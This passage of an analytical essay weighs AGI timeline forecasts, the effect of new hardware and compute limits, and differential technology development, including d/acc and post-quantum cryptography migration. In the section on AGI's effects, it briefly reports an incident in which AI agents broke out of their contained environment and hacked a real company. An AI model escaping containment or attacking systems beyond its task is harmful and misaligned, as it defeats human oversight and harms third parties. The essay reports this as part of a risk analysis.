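In a 2021 reply to Cotra's report, Yudkowsky argued that its whole method was wrong. He said the date of AGI depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much compute AGI takes given that knowledge, and that forecasters can extrapolate only the first. He thought they could learn little about the third from the brain, because developers will use compute very differently from a brain. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

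Yudkowsky also thought these estimates would predictably be too high. Someone had once based a forecast on the roughly 10⁴³ calculations evolution used to produce the human brain. That number looked absurd once researchers had a way to train a network that took far less computing than evolving one. Yudkowsky expected them to find other methods by 2050 that would make Cotra's training run look just as wasteful. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, but as a smooth yearly improvement. Yudkowsky argued that a new method may use computing in an entirely different way.

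Events have partly supported him. In 2024 developers began training models to reason by rewarding correct answers, which produced faster gains than making models bigger. 80,000 Hours finds that a new driver of progress like this has come along every year or two. But reasoning models are still large neural networks that run on GPUs, and training them still takes enormous amounts of compute. The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have done surprisingly well. Around 2000, for example, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg (who later co-founded DeepMind) predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

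Yudkowsky's objection applies to hardware too. Cotra's forecast extended the price trend of conventional chips, so it did not allow for a new kind of computer that suddenly cuts the price of computation, or that suits an algorithm nobody uses now because GPUs run it badly.

### What current models assume

The AI Futures Project extends the trend in METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI models can complete, until AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how fast AI would improve after that. This method doesn't use the brain to estimate how much compute AGI needs.

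This model takes as an input a forecast of how much compute the leading company will have. The forecasters allow for slower growth as companies reach the limits of chip production, investment and energy. They don't model AI speeding up hardware research or chip production, and a new computing paradigm could enter the model only as a change to the compute forecast.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the model's forecast by hand to account for AI's effect on hardware, which the model leaves out. The model gave a 43% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because AI might improve chips and build more of them in that time. His adjustment changes the forecast for what happens after AI automates coding, but has little effect on the forecast for when AI automates coding. This seems reasonable, since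 a new chip takes two to three years to develop.

An older model by Tom Davidson includes hardware research that AI can partly automate, but hardware still improves gradually, with no sudden switch to another kind of computer. Davidson's own settings gave AGI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out much of the detail in the AI Futures Project's model and gets a similar answer. It assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates. The date depends most on two factors that are not properties of chips: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how much extra compute it takes to automate more of the work.

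### How many years could better hardware save?

Suppose training compute grows by a factor G each year, and a new kind of hardware suddenly does k times as much calculation for the same money. The hardware brings a compute milestone forward by the time that ordinary growth would have taken to provide the same increase:

years saved = ln(k) ÷ ln(G)

If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, tenfold better hardware saves about 1.5 years. If companies stop increasing their spending and compute grows only through price-performance gains of 40% a year, the same hardware saves nearly seven years. A new paradigm therefore matters most when growth in conventional computing has slowed.

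Here are the results with recent growth rates:

| What grows | Growth per year | Years saved by tenfold better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5-fold | 1.4 |
| Total AI compute in 2026 (80,000 Hours) | 3-fold | 2.1 |
| Total AI compute from 2029, if chip production slows (80,000 Hours) | 1.5-fold | 5.7 |
| Calculation per dollar alone, with flat spending (Epoch AI) | 1.49-fold | 5.8 |

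These figures leave out better algorithms, which also bring the milestone closer. At the recent 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, tenfold better hardware saves only 11 months. If compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year but better algorithms still triple its value each year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold and the saving is about 1.5 years again. Tenfold better hardware saves nearly seven years only if progress on algorithms stalls along with growth in spending. Both could plausibly stall together, because researchers need compute for experiments and would have less of it than they expected. For the same reason, better hardware would also speed up work on algorithms, which the formula leaves out.

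The hardware also has to arrive before developers reach AGI without it. Suppose AGI takes 100 times as much training compute as today's best models, and the tenfold better hardware is five years away. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, developers reach the target on GPUs in about three years, and the new hardware comes too late to help. If compute grows 40% a year, they need nearly 14 years on GPUs, and the new hardware cuts that to under seven.

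A forecaster can then multiply the saving by the chance that the hardware is ready. The chance is lower when growth is fast, because there is less time to develop anything. The chances below are invented:

| Growth in training compute | Years saved if ready | Chance of being ready | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | 1.5 | 5% | 4 weeks |
| 40% a year | 6.8 | 30% | 2 years |

If the slow case has a 30% chance of happening, the average date of AGI becomes about eight months earlier. Over 90% of that shift comes from the slow case. So the possibility of a new kind of computer should make very late dates less likely but hardly change a forecaster's median.

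Even these figures are too high, because companies can't replace all their chips at once. If 5% of spending on computing goes to the new hardware in its first year, total compute rises by a factor of 1.45 (0.95 + 0.05 × 10). That saves about three months when compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and about 13 months when it grows 40% a year.

Most of the optical, analog and neuromorphic results so far are also for running models, not training them. If a company uses half its GPUs to run models and a new chip takes over all of that work, the company can at most double its training compute, which saves about five and a half months at the faster rate. The "tenfold" lead also has to be measured against the GPUs on sale when the new hardware launches.

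### Can the growth in compute continue?

The value of new hardware therefore depends heavily on whether companies can keep buying conventional chips at the present rate. The best argument that they can is their revenue. 80,000 Hours puts the leading AI companies' revenue at about $100 billion a year in autumn 2026. It grew 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026.

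Revenue would reach $10 trillion a year in a little over four years if it grew 3-fold annually, and in less than three if it grew 5.5-fold. Either rate would bring in enough to pay for the next hundredfold increase in training compute, which could cost trillions of dollars. But $10 trillion is just under a tenth of the world economy, so revenue can't grow at these rates for much longer than that. Growth would slow much earlier if AI stopped taking on new kinds of work.

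Money can't immediately produce more chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes all the leading AI chips. AI's share of TSMC's most advanced production used to be small, so AI companies could get more chips by outbidding phone makers. They now take about half of that production, so after one more doubling they will have to wait for TSMC to build new factories.

Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that even if ASML makes as many as it can, world chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also gets 30% better a year, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five. The formula gives a similar range, from about 2.9 years if algorithms kept tripling the value of compute to 5.4 years if all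 the progress came from compute.

Electricity could be another limit. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would take 40% or more. The country could build enough power stations, but it would need many skilled workers and permits. Hiring is also a limit, because the whole field can't keep growing tenfold every few years, as OpenAI did when it went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If growth in compute and in the number of researchers both slow sharply, 80,000 Hours expects progress that now takes two years to take five to seven.

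High revenue would make some of these limits easier to overcome. TSMC has invested about $150 billion over the past five years, a small sum compared with trillions of dollars in AI revenue. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the present price for it. But overcoming these limits can still be slow. Memory manufacturers expect the current shortage to last for years, despite record prices and plenty of buyers.

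Forecasters have also expected slowdowns that didn't happen. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the AI Futures Project, thought progress would probably slow within a year or two. One reason was that reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, had started from a tiny share of training compute and could grow very fast only until it made up most of that compute. It has now reached that point, according to 80,000 Hours, but benchmark progress sped up in 2026. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance.

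If growth slows around 2030, a new kind of chip would help most if it avoided whatever caused the slowdown. If lithography machines were scarce, a chip that older factories could make would be valuable even if it were no faster than a GPU. IBM's NorthPole, for example, performs well on a manufacturing process several generations old. A chip that needed TSMC's most advanced factories would have to compete with GPUs for the same machines. If power were scarce, calculation per watt would matter more.

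A slowdown would also give investors a strong reason to fund alternative chips. But if they start only when growth slows in 2029, those chips probably won't be available in large numbers until the mid-2030s.

80,000 Hours therefore puts most of its probability before 2036 rather than spreading it evenly over the coming decades. Very roughly, it gives a 40% chance to AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to this happening later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a much longer wait. If AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by about 2028–2032, the chance of it arriving in any given later year falls.

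### Forecasts in late 2026

Most recent forecasts put AGI well before the mid-2030s, but they are about different milestones:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg, DeepMind co-founder | September 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people can | 50% by 2028 |
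| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| METR's simple model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | about 2032 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting platforms, combined | December 2025 | AGI, on several definitions | 50% by 2030 |
| Survey of AI academics | 2023 | Machines that beat people at every task | median 2047 |
| Same survey | 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | median 2116 |

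The survey is old, but it shows how much the wording of a question can affect forecasts. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the academics put the two milestones 69 years apart.

Hassabis has one of the strictest definitions of AGI. In January 2026 he said it should be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or invent a new genre of art, and that it should have physical skills. He thought this was five to ten years away. By October he thought it was two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

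Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, shares the definition but agrees with the January forecast. He doesn't expect AGI this decade, because today's systems are so far from that kind of invention. AI has since solved many open problems in mathematics, which makes his position harder to defend. But Hassabis's test was to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, which he considers much harder than proving one.

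Legg expects "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If minimal AGI comes in 2028, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's AGI sounds much like Legg's full AGI, so their forecasts seem to differ by several years.

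In September 2026, Legg was still comfortable with his 50% estimate and thought it premature to say AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model. By the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland's median date for AI that can do all AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

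That one report moved Lifland's date by about three years, twice as much as tenfold better hardware would save at 4.5-fold annual growth. It had little to do with hardware, since METR had ruled out extra compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. Forecasters would probably improve their estimates more with better data on AI research than with news about optical or quantum computers.

Naam thinks existing data count against the shortest forecasts. The length of task that AI could handle with an 80% success rate in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Four months at one company isn't much evidence about a trend. But the data come from real work rather than a benchmark, and Anthropic hasn't published similar data that could settle the matter.

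### The date of AGI and the date of its effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, think its arrival date matters less than most people assume. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took time to spread. They later added that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, according to TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*.

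Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, though in one of their tests expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes.

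Adoption figures give them some support. In the accounting firm PwC's latest global survey of workers, only 14% used generative AI every day and 6% used AI agents, according to Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*. But revenue growing 5.5-fold a year means some customers are adopting AI very quickly. A few heavy users could change an industry even if most workers rarely use AI.

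Their argument applies much better to benefits than to risks. A hospital has to buy an AI system, check it and train its staff before patients gain anything, but an attacker can skip these steps. 80,000 Hours describes an incident in which a large team of AI agents found previously unknown software flaws, broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them and hacked a real company. AI can also speed up AI research as soon as an AI company's own staff start using it. So some effects could come within months of AGI, or before it, while others take decades.

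For AGI's slower effects, speeding up the rest of the process may help more than getting AGI sooner. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 and researchers immediately start work on a new drug. If AI halves the usual five years before the first trial, but trials and approval still take eight, patients get the drug in mid-2040. If AGI arrived two years sooner, they would get it in mid-2038. If AGI still arrived in 2030 but trials and approval took four years, they would get it in mid-2036. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study such delays, including what prevents computer simulations from replacing some drug tests and how regulators could work differently.

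## Can the fields that lag behind AI be brought forward?

Governments and funders can sometimes speed up a slow field, as Kapoor and colleagues hope to do with drug testing. Bostrom advised doing so selectively, so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. His advice becomes more urgent if AI is going to outpace other fields.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the advice into a framework for funders and regulators. They suggest delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. One member of the team, Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples like these:

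| Kind of technology | Effect on the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates it or makes it worse | Experiments that make a virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Makes the risky technology itself safer | Code locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Limits the harm without changing the risky technology | Vaccines against a whole class of viruses |
| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power instead of fossil fuels |

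Safety devices can fail if they come late. The United States began fitting code locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, by which time the military was used to working without them. Officers resented the locks and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

### Order or speed?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2014 that the order of progress matters far more for the distant future than its overall speed. Growth has physical limits, so progress will have nearly stopped by the distant future, however fast it is now. If the world of 1800 had suddenly acquired everything the world of 1900 had, people in the nineteenth century would have been much better off, but later events would have come 100 years sooner. The dangers would have come sooner too, because people create most of them.

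Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 2035 and the defence against it in 2040. If everything arrives three years early, people are still exposed for five years. If only the defence arrives three years early, they are exposed for two. (A lasting speed-up would also shorten the gap, but attackers could do more in each year of it.)

One objection is that the timing of asteroid strikes and supervolcano eruptions doesn't depend on technological progress, so faster progress would leave people better prepared for them. Christiano put such outside risks at less than 0.01% a year. On that estimate, being ready ten years sooner would avoid at most a 0.1% chance of disaster. He also agreed that general progress matters most for people living in the next century, so someone who mainly wants to help today's patients has good reason to speed up medicine, regardless of the order in which technologies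 arrive.

### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of the idea defensive acceleration. He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out within two months. In this scenario, buildings already filter their air, and about 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus nearby and stay home if they test positive.

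The criticism Buterin found most convincing was that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people can't build all these defences in time, so somebody also has to slow AI down. He partly accepts this. He would start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. One way would be to build large AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign a weekly approval. A pause of that length could be very useful for fixing software, but drug trials and approval can take eight years.

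*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Vitalik Buterin's plan depends on people approving of those who build defensive technology, while culture often follows incentives. Some investors are interested, but they still need something they can sell. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by Buterin's idea.

### Why protective work is short of money

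A company can charge its customers but not everybody else who benefits from its product. In an invented example, a system that stops people from ordering the genes of dangerous viruses costs $20 million to develop and prevents $200 million of expected harm. Most of the people it protects will never order DNA, so they won't pay for the system. If the companies that sell DNA would pay only $5 million, no investor will fund it. A DNA company might even prefer not to screen orders, because customers who don't want to wait could go to a rival that doesn't screen.

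Funders can make protective research financially worthwhile in several ways. A grant covers costs upfront, whether or not the project succeeds, while a prize rewards only success. With a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a certain amount at a set price, which gives a company a reason to build a factory as well as do the research. Regulators can create a market by requiring people to use the safer product. AI companies could reserve compute for protective research, so its researchers don't have to outbid paying customers.

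Suppose a vaccine costs $40 million to develop, has a one in four chance of working, and would then earn $60 million. The expected income is only $15 million, so no company starts. A $25 million grant would close the gap, and so would a promise to pay an extra $100 million if the vaccine works. Either costs the funder $25 million on average. With the promise, the funder pays nothing if the vaccine fails, but the company has to raise the whole $40 million up front.

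The money may also crowd out other research, as Christiano warned in *Contributing to tech progress* (2013). If a grant for vaccines mostly attracts people who were working on antibiotics, the public gains much less than it seems to.

### The case of solar power

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more. Sandberg thinks they are poor models, because military rivalry led a superpower to spend a noticeable share of its budget on each.

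Solar power is a more useful example. At first it was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but governments and researchers kept supporting it as a substitute. The price of a solar module has fallen about 20% with each doubling of total shipments. Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, whose purchases helped to lower the price further.

Subsidies may have caused only part of the fall in costs. If experience explains half of the fall, as it did in wartime production, each extra doubling of cumulative production that subsidies pay for cuts the price by about 11% rather than 20%. Ten such doublings would still cut it by two-thirds.

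Solar manufacturers make the same panel millions of times, which gives them many chances to improve. Buying more of a drug doesn't shorten its trial, so purchase commitments probably do less to speed up medicine than subsidies did for solar power.

### Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Governments and companies are now trying to get post-quantum cryptography ready years ahead of the threat from quantum computers. Public-key cryptography lets computers agree on a secret key over an open network and prove their identity with digital signatures. Post-quantum cryptography replaces the usual public-key methods, RSA and elliptic curves, with ones that should withstand quantum computers.

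The US standards agency NIST spent about ten years choosing the replacements. It released three standards on August 13, 2024, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. ML-KEM is for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures. SLH-DSA is a slower signature method based on different mathematics, as a backup in case ML-DSA fails.

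In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up their migration to post-quantum cryptography. Vought (2026), director of the White House budget office, set out the deadlines in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* describes the separate rules for national security systems. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* report the British dates, which are advice from the National Cyber Security Centre.

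| Deadline | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Buyers for US national security systems | New equipment must resist quantum attacks |
| End of 2030 | US federal agencies | New key agreement in the most important systems |
| January 1, 2031 | UK organisations with critical systems or valuable data | Highest-priority work |
| 2031 | US federal agencies | New signatures in the most important systems |
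| 2035 | US federal agencies and large UK organisations | Everything else |

Key agreement comes first because spies can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. If a hospital sends a record in 2027 that must stay secret for 30 years, a quantum computer built at any time before 2057 could expose it. An attacker who wants to forge a signature, by contrast, needs a quantum computer while systems still accept the old signatures.

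The first part of the migration has gone quickly. Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of internet traffic, turned on post-quantum encryption for all its customers' websites in 2022. The protected share of human traffic to its network rose from 29% at the start of 2025 to 52% that December, according to BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks shaped the* (2025). It had passed 65% by April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026) and reached 73% by December. A few companies control the main browsers and networks, so they could upgrade a huge number of users without the users having to do anything.

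But Cloudflare stands between the visitor and the website's own server, and only 18% of those servers support the new encryption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. A message can therefore be safe from quantum computers between the visitor and Cloudflare but not between Cloudflare and the server. Even the protected connections still use old signatures to prove the website's identity.

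Signatures are much harder to replace, because every program and supplier that checks one has to change too. Cloudflare expects this to take years. Some devices have the method for checking signatures built into their hardware, so their owners may have to buy new devices. The security company Qryptonic (2025), summarising a NIST paper, reports that an earlier and smaller change, from the Triple DES cipher to AES, took 23 years.

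Organisations that wait for a clear warning before moving to quantum-resistant encryption will probably start too late. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) cites conservative estimates that quantum computers will break today's encryption less than three years after they first beat ordinary computers at factoring. The US government's migration plan runs for nine years. The warning may also not be public. When Google found a much better quantum attack on elliptic curves in spring 2026, it published a proof that it had the algorithm without releasing it.

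### The warnings of December 2026

AI has made the migration more urgent and has also raised doubts about the replacements. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack doesn't threaten either standard as used today. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a cryptographer at Cornell, said it would need computing resources far beyond anything realistic. But Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run.

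Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. It called the threat significant and urged operators of national security systems to migrate faster. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it also said recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*. The agencies didn't name the affected methods or say that anyone had broken RSA or elliptic curves.

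Outsiders can't tell how serious the unpublished discoveries are, but some companies are acting as if they matter. Cloudflare's chief executive said the company had received a briefing, and the next day it moved its deadline for full migration from 2029 to 2027. Cloudflare sells security services, so it benefits if customers worry. On March 15, 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use a common type of elliptic-curve key, according to IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas* (2026).

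Cryptographers advise organisations not to wait for standards that nobody doubts, because RSA would take far fewer quantum resources to break than the new methods. A hybrid system, which combines an old method with a new one, is safer during the switch because an attacker has to break both.

Organisations can also make the next replacement easier. Vought wants agencies to choose their encryption method in a settings file, so that they can change it without rewriting the software. This could matter most for key agreement, because only one of the three standards, ML-KEM, covers it.

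### What to do now and what to leave to AI

Funders could save money by waiting until AI can do some of the work cheaply. Suppose that from the start of 2029, AI does analysis ten times as fast as people but doesn't speed up physical work. A funder can start a four-year project at the beginning of 2027 or wait for the AI:

| Four years of | Finished if started in 2027 | Finished if started in 2029 | Time gained by starting early |
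|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | March 2029 | May 2029 | about 10 weeks |
| Physical work | end of 2030 | end of 2032 | 2 years |

In both cases, starting early means paying for two extra years of work before the AI arrives. If that work is analysis, it saves only ten weeks. The saving is the same if two years of design have to come before four years of construction, because AI would soon catch up on the design. To save much time, the funder has to start physical work that doesn't depend on the design, such as building a factory that can make many kinds of vaccine or setting up hospitals to run trials.

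Waiting is risky if the AI might arrive late. If it came in 2035 instead of 2029, a funder who waited for it would get the analysis more than four years later than one who started in 2027. Attackers may also get the AI as soon as defenders do. Some early analysis is therefore worth paying for as insurance, especially if it trains people who can later check the AI's work.

Encryption involves both kinds of work. Finding every place where an old program uses RSA is mostly analysis, and Vought already tells agencies to automate it where they can. But agencies can't replace their hardware until they know which devices are vulnerable, and better AI in 2030 can't protect data copied in 2027. Buying the right equipment now also costs less than replacing equipment early. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA gave this as a reason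 to include the new requirements in purchases.

### Predicting what a technology will do

People often misjudge new technologies. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used his work in their stealth bomber project.

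Sandberg replies that prediction is sometimes fairly easy, especially when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, and cryptographers have known for decades that a large quantum computer would break RSA. The overall effect of something as general as a better language model is much harder to predict.

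Many tools help both attackers and defenders. An AI system that finds flaws in a new cipher before anyone adopts it could find flaws in one that banks already use. Some defences depend on the dangerous technology, so delaying that technology delays them too. Funders can avoid part of the problem by choosing tools with a simple protective use, such as air filters. When a tool helps both sides, who gets it first matters. AI companies gave defenders a head start when they took their cryptographic discoveries to the US government.

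### When rivals won't cooperate

Countries and companies may refuse to slow down because they fear that a rival will go first. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how this can become a race to the bottom, in which each side takes more risk because others will bear some of the harm. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities and few people want it. Advanced AI needs huge data centres, but many people want it.

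Protective work needs much less agreement than withholding a dangerous technology. Suppose ten laboratories could each release such a technology, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe. If they decide independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one releases it. Suppose five funders consider a useful defence, and each has a 30% chance of seeing its value. If they also decide independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one pays for it. One funder may be enough to develop a vaccine or an encryption method, though many more people have to adopt it before it protects everyone.
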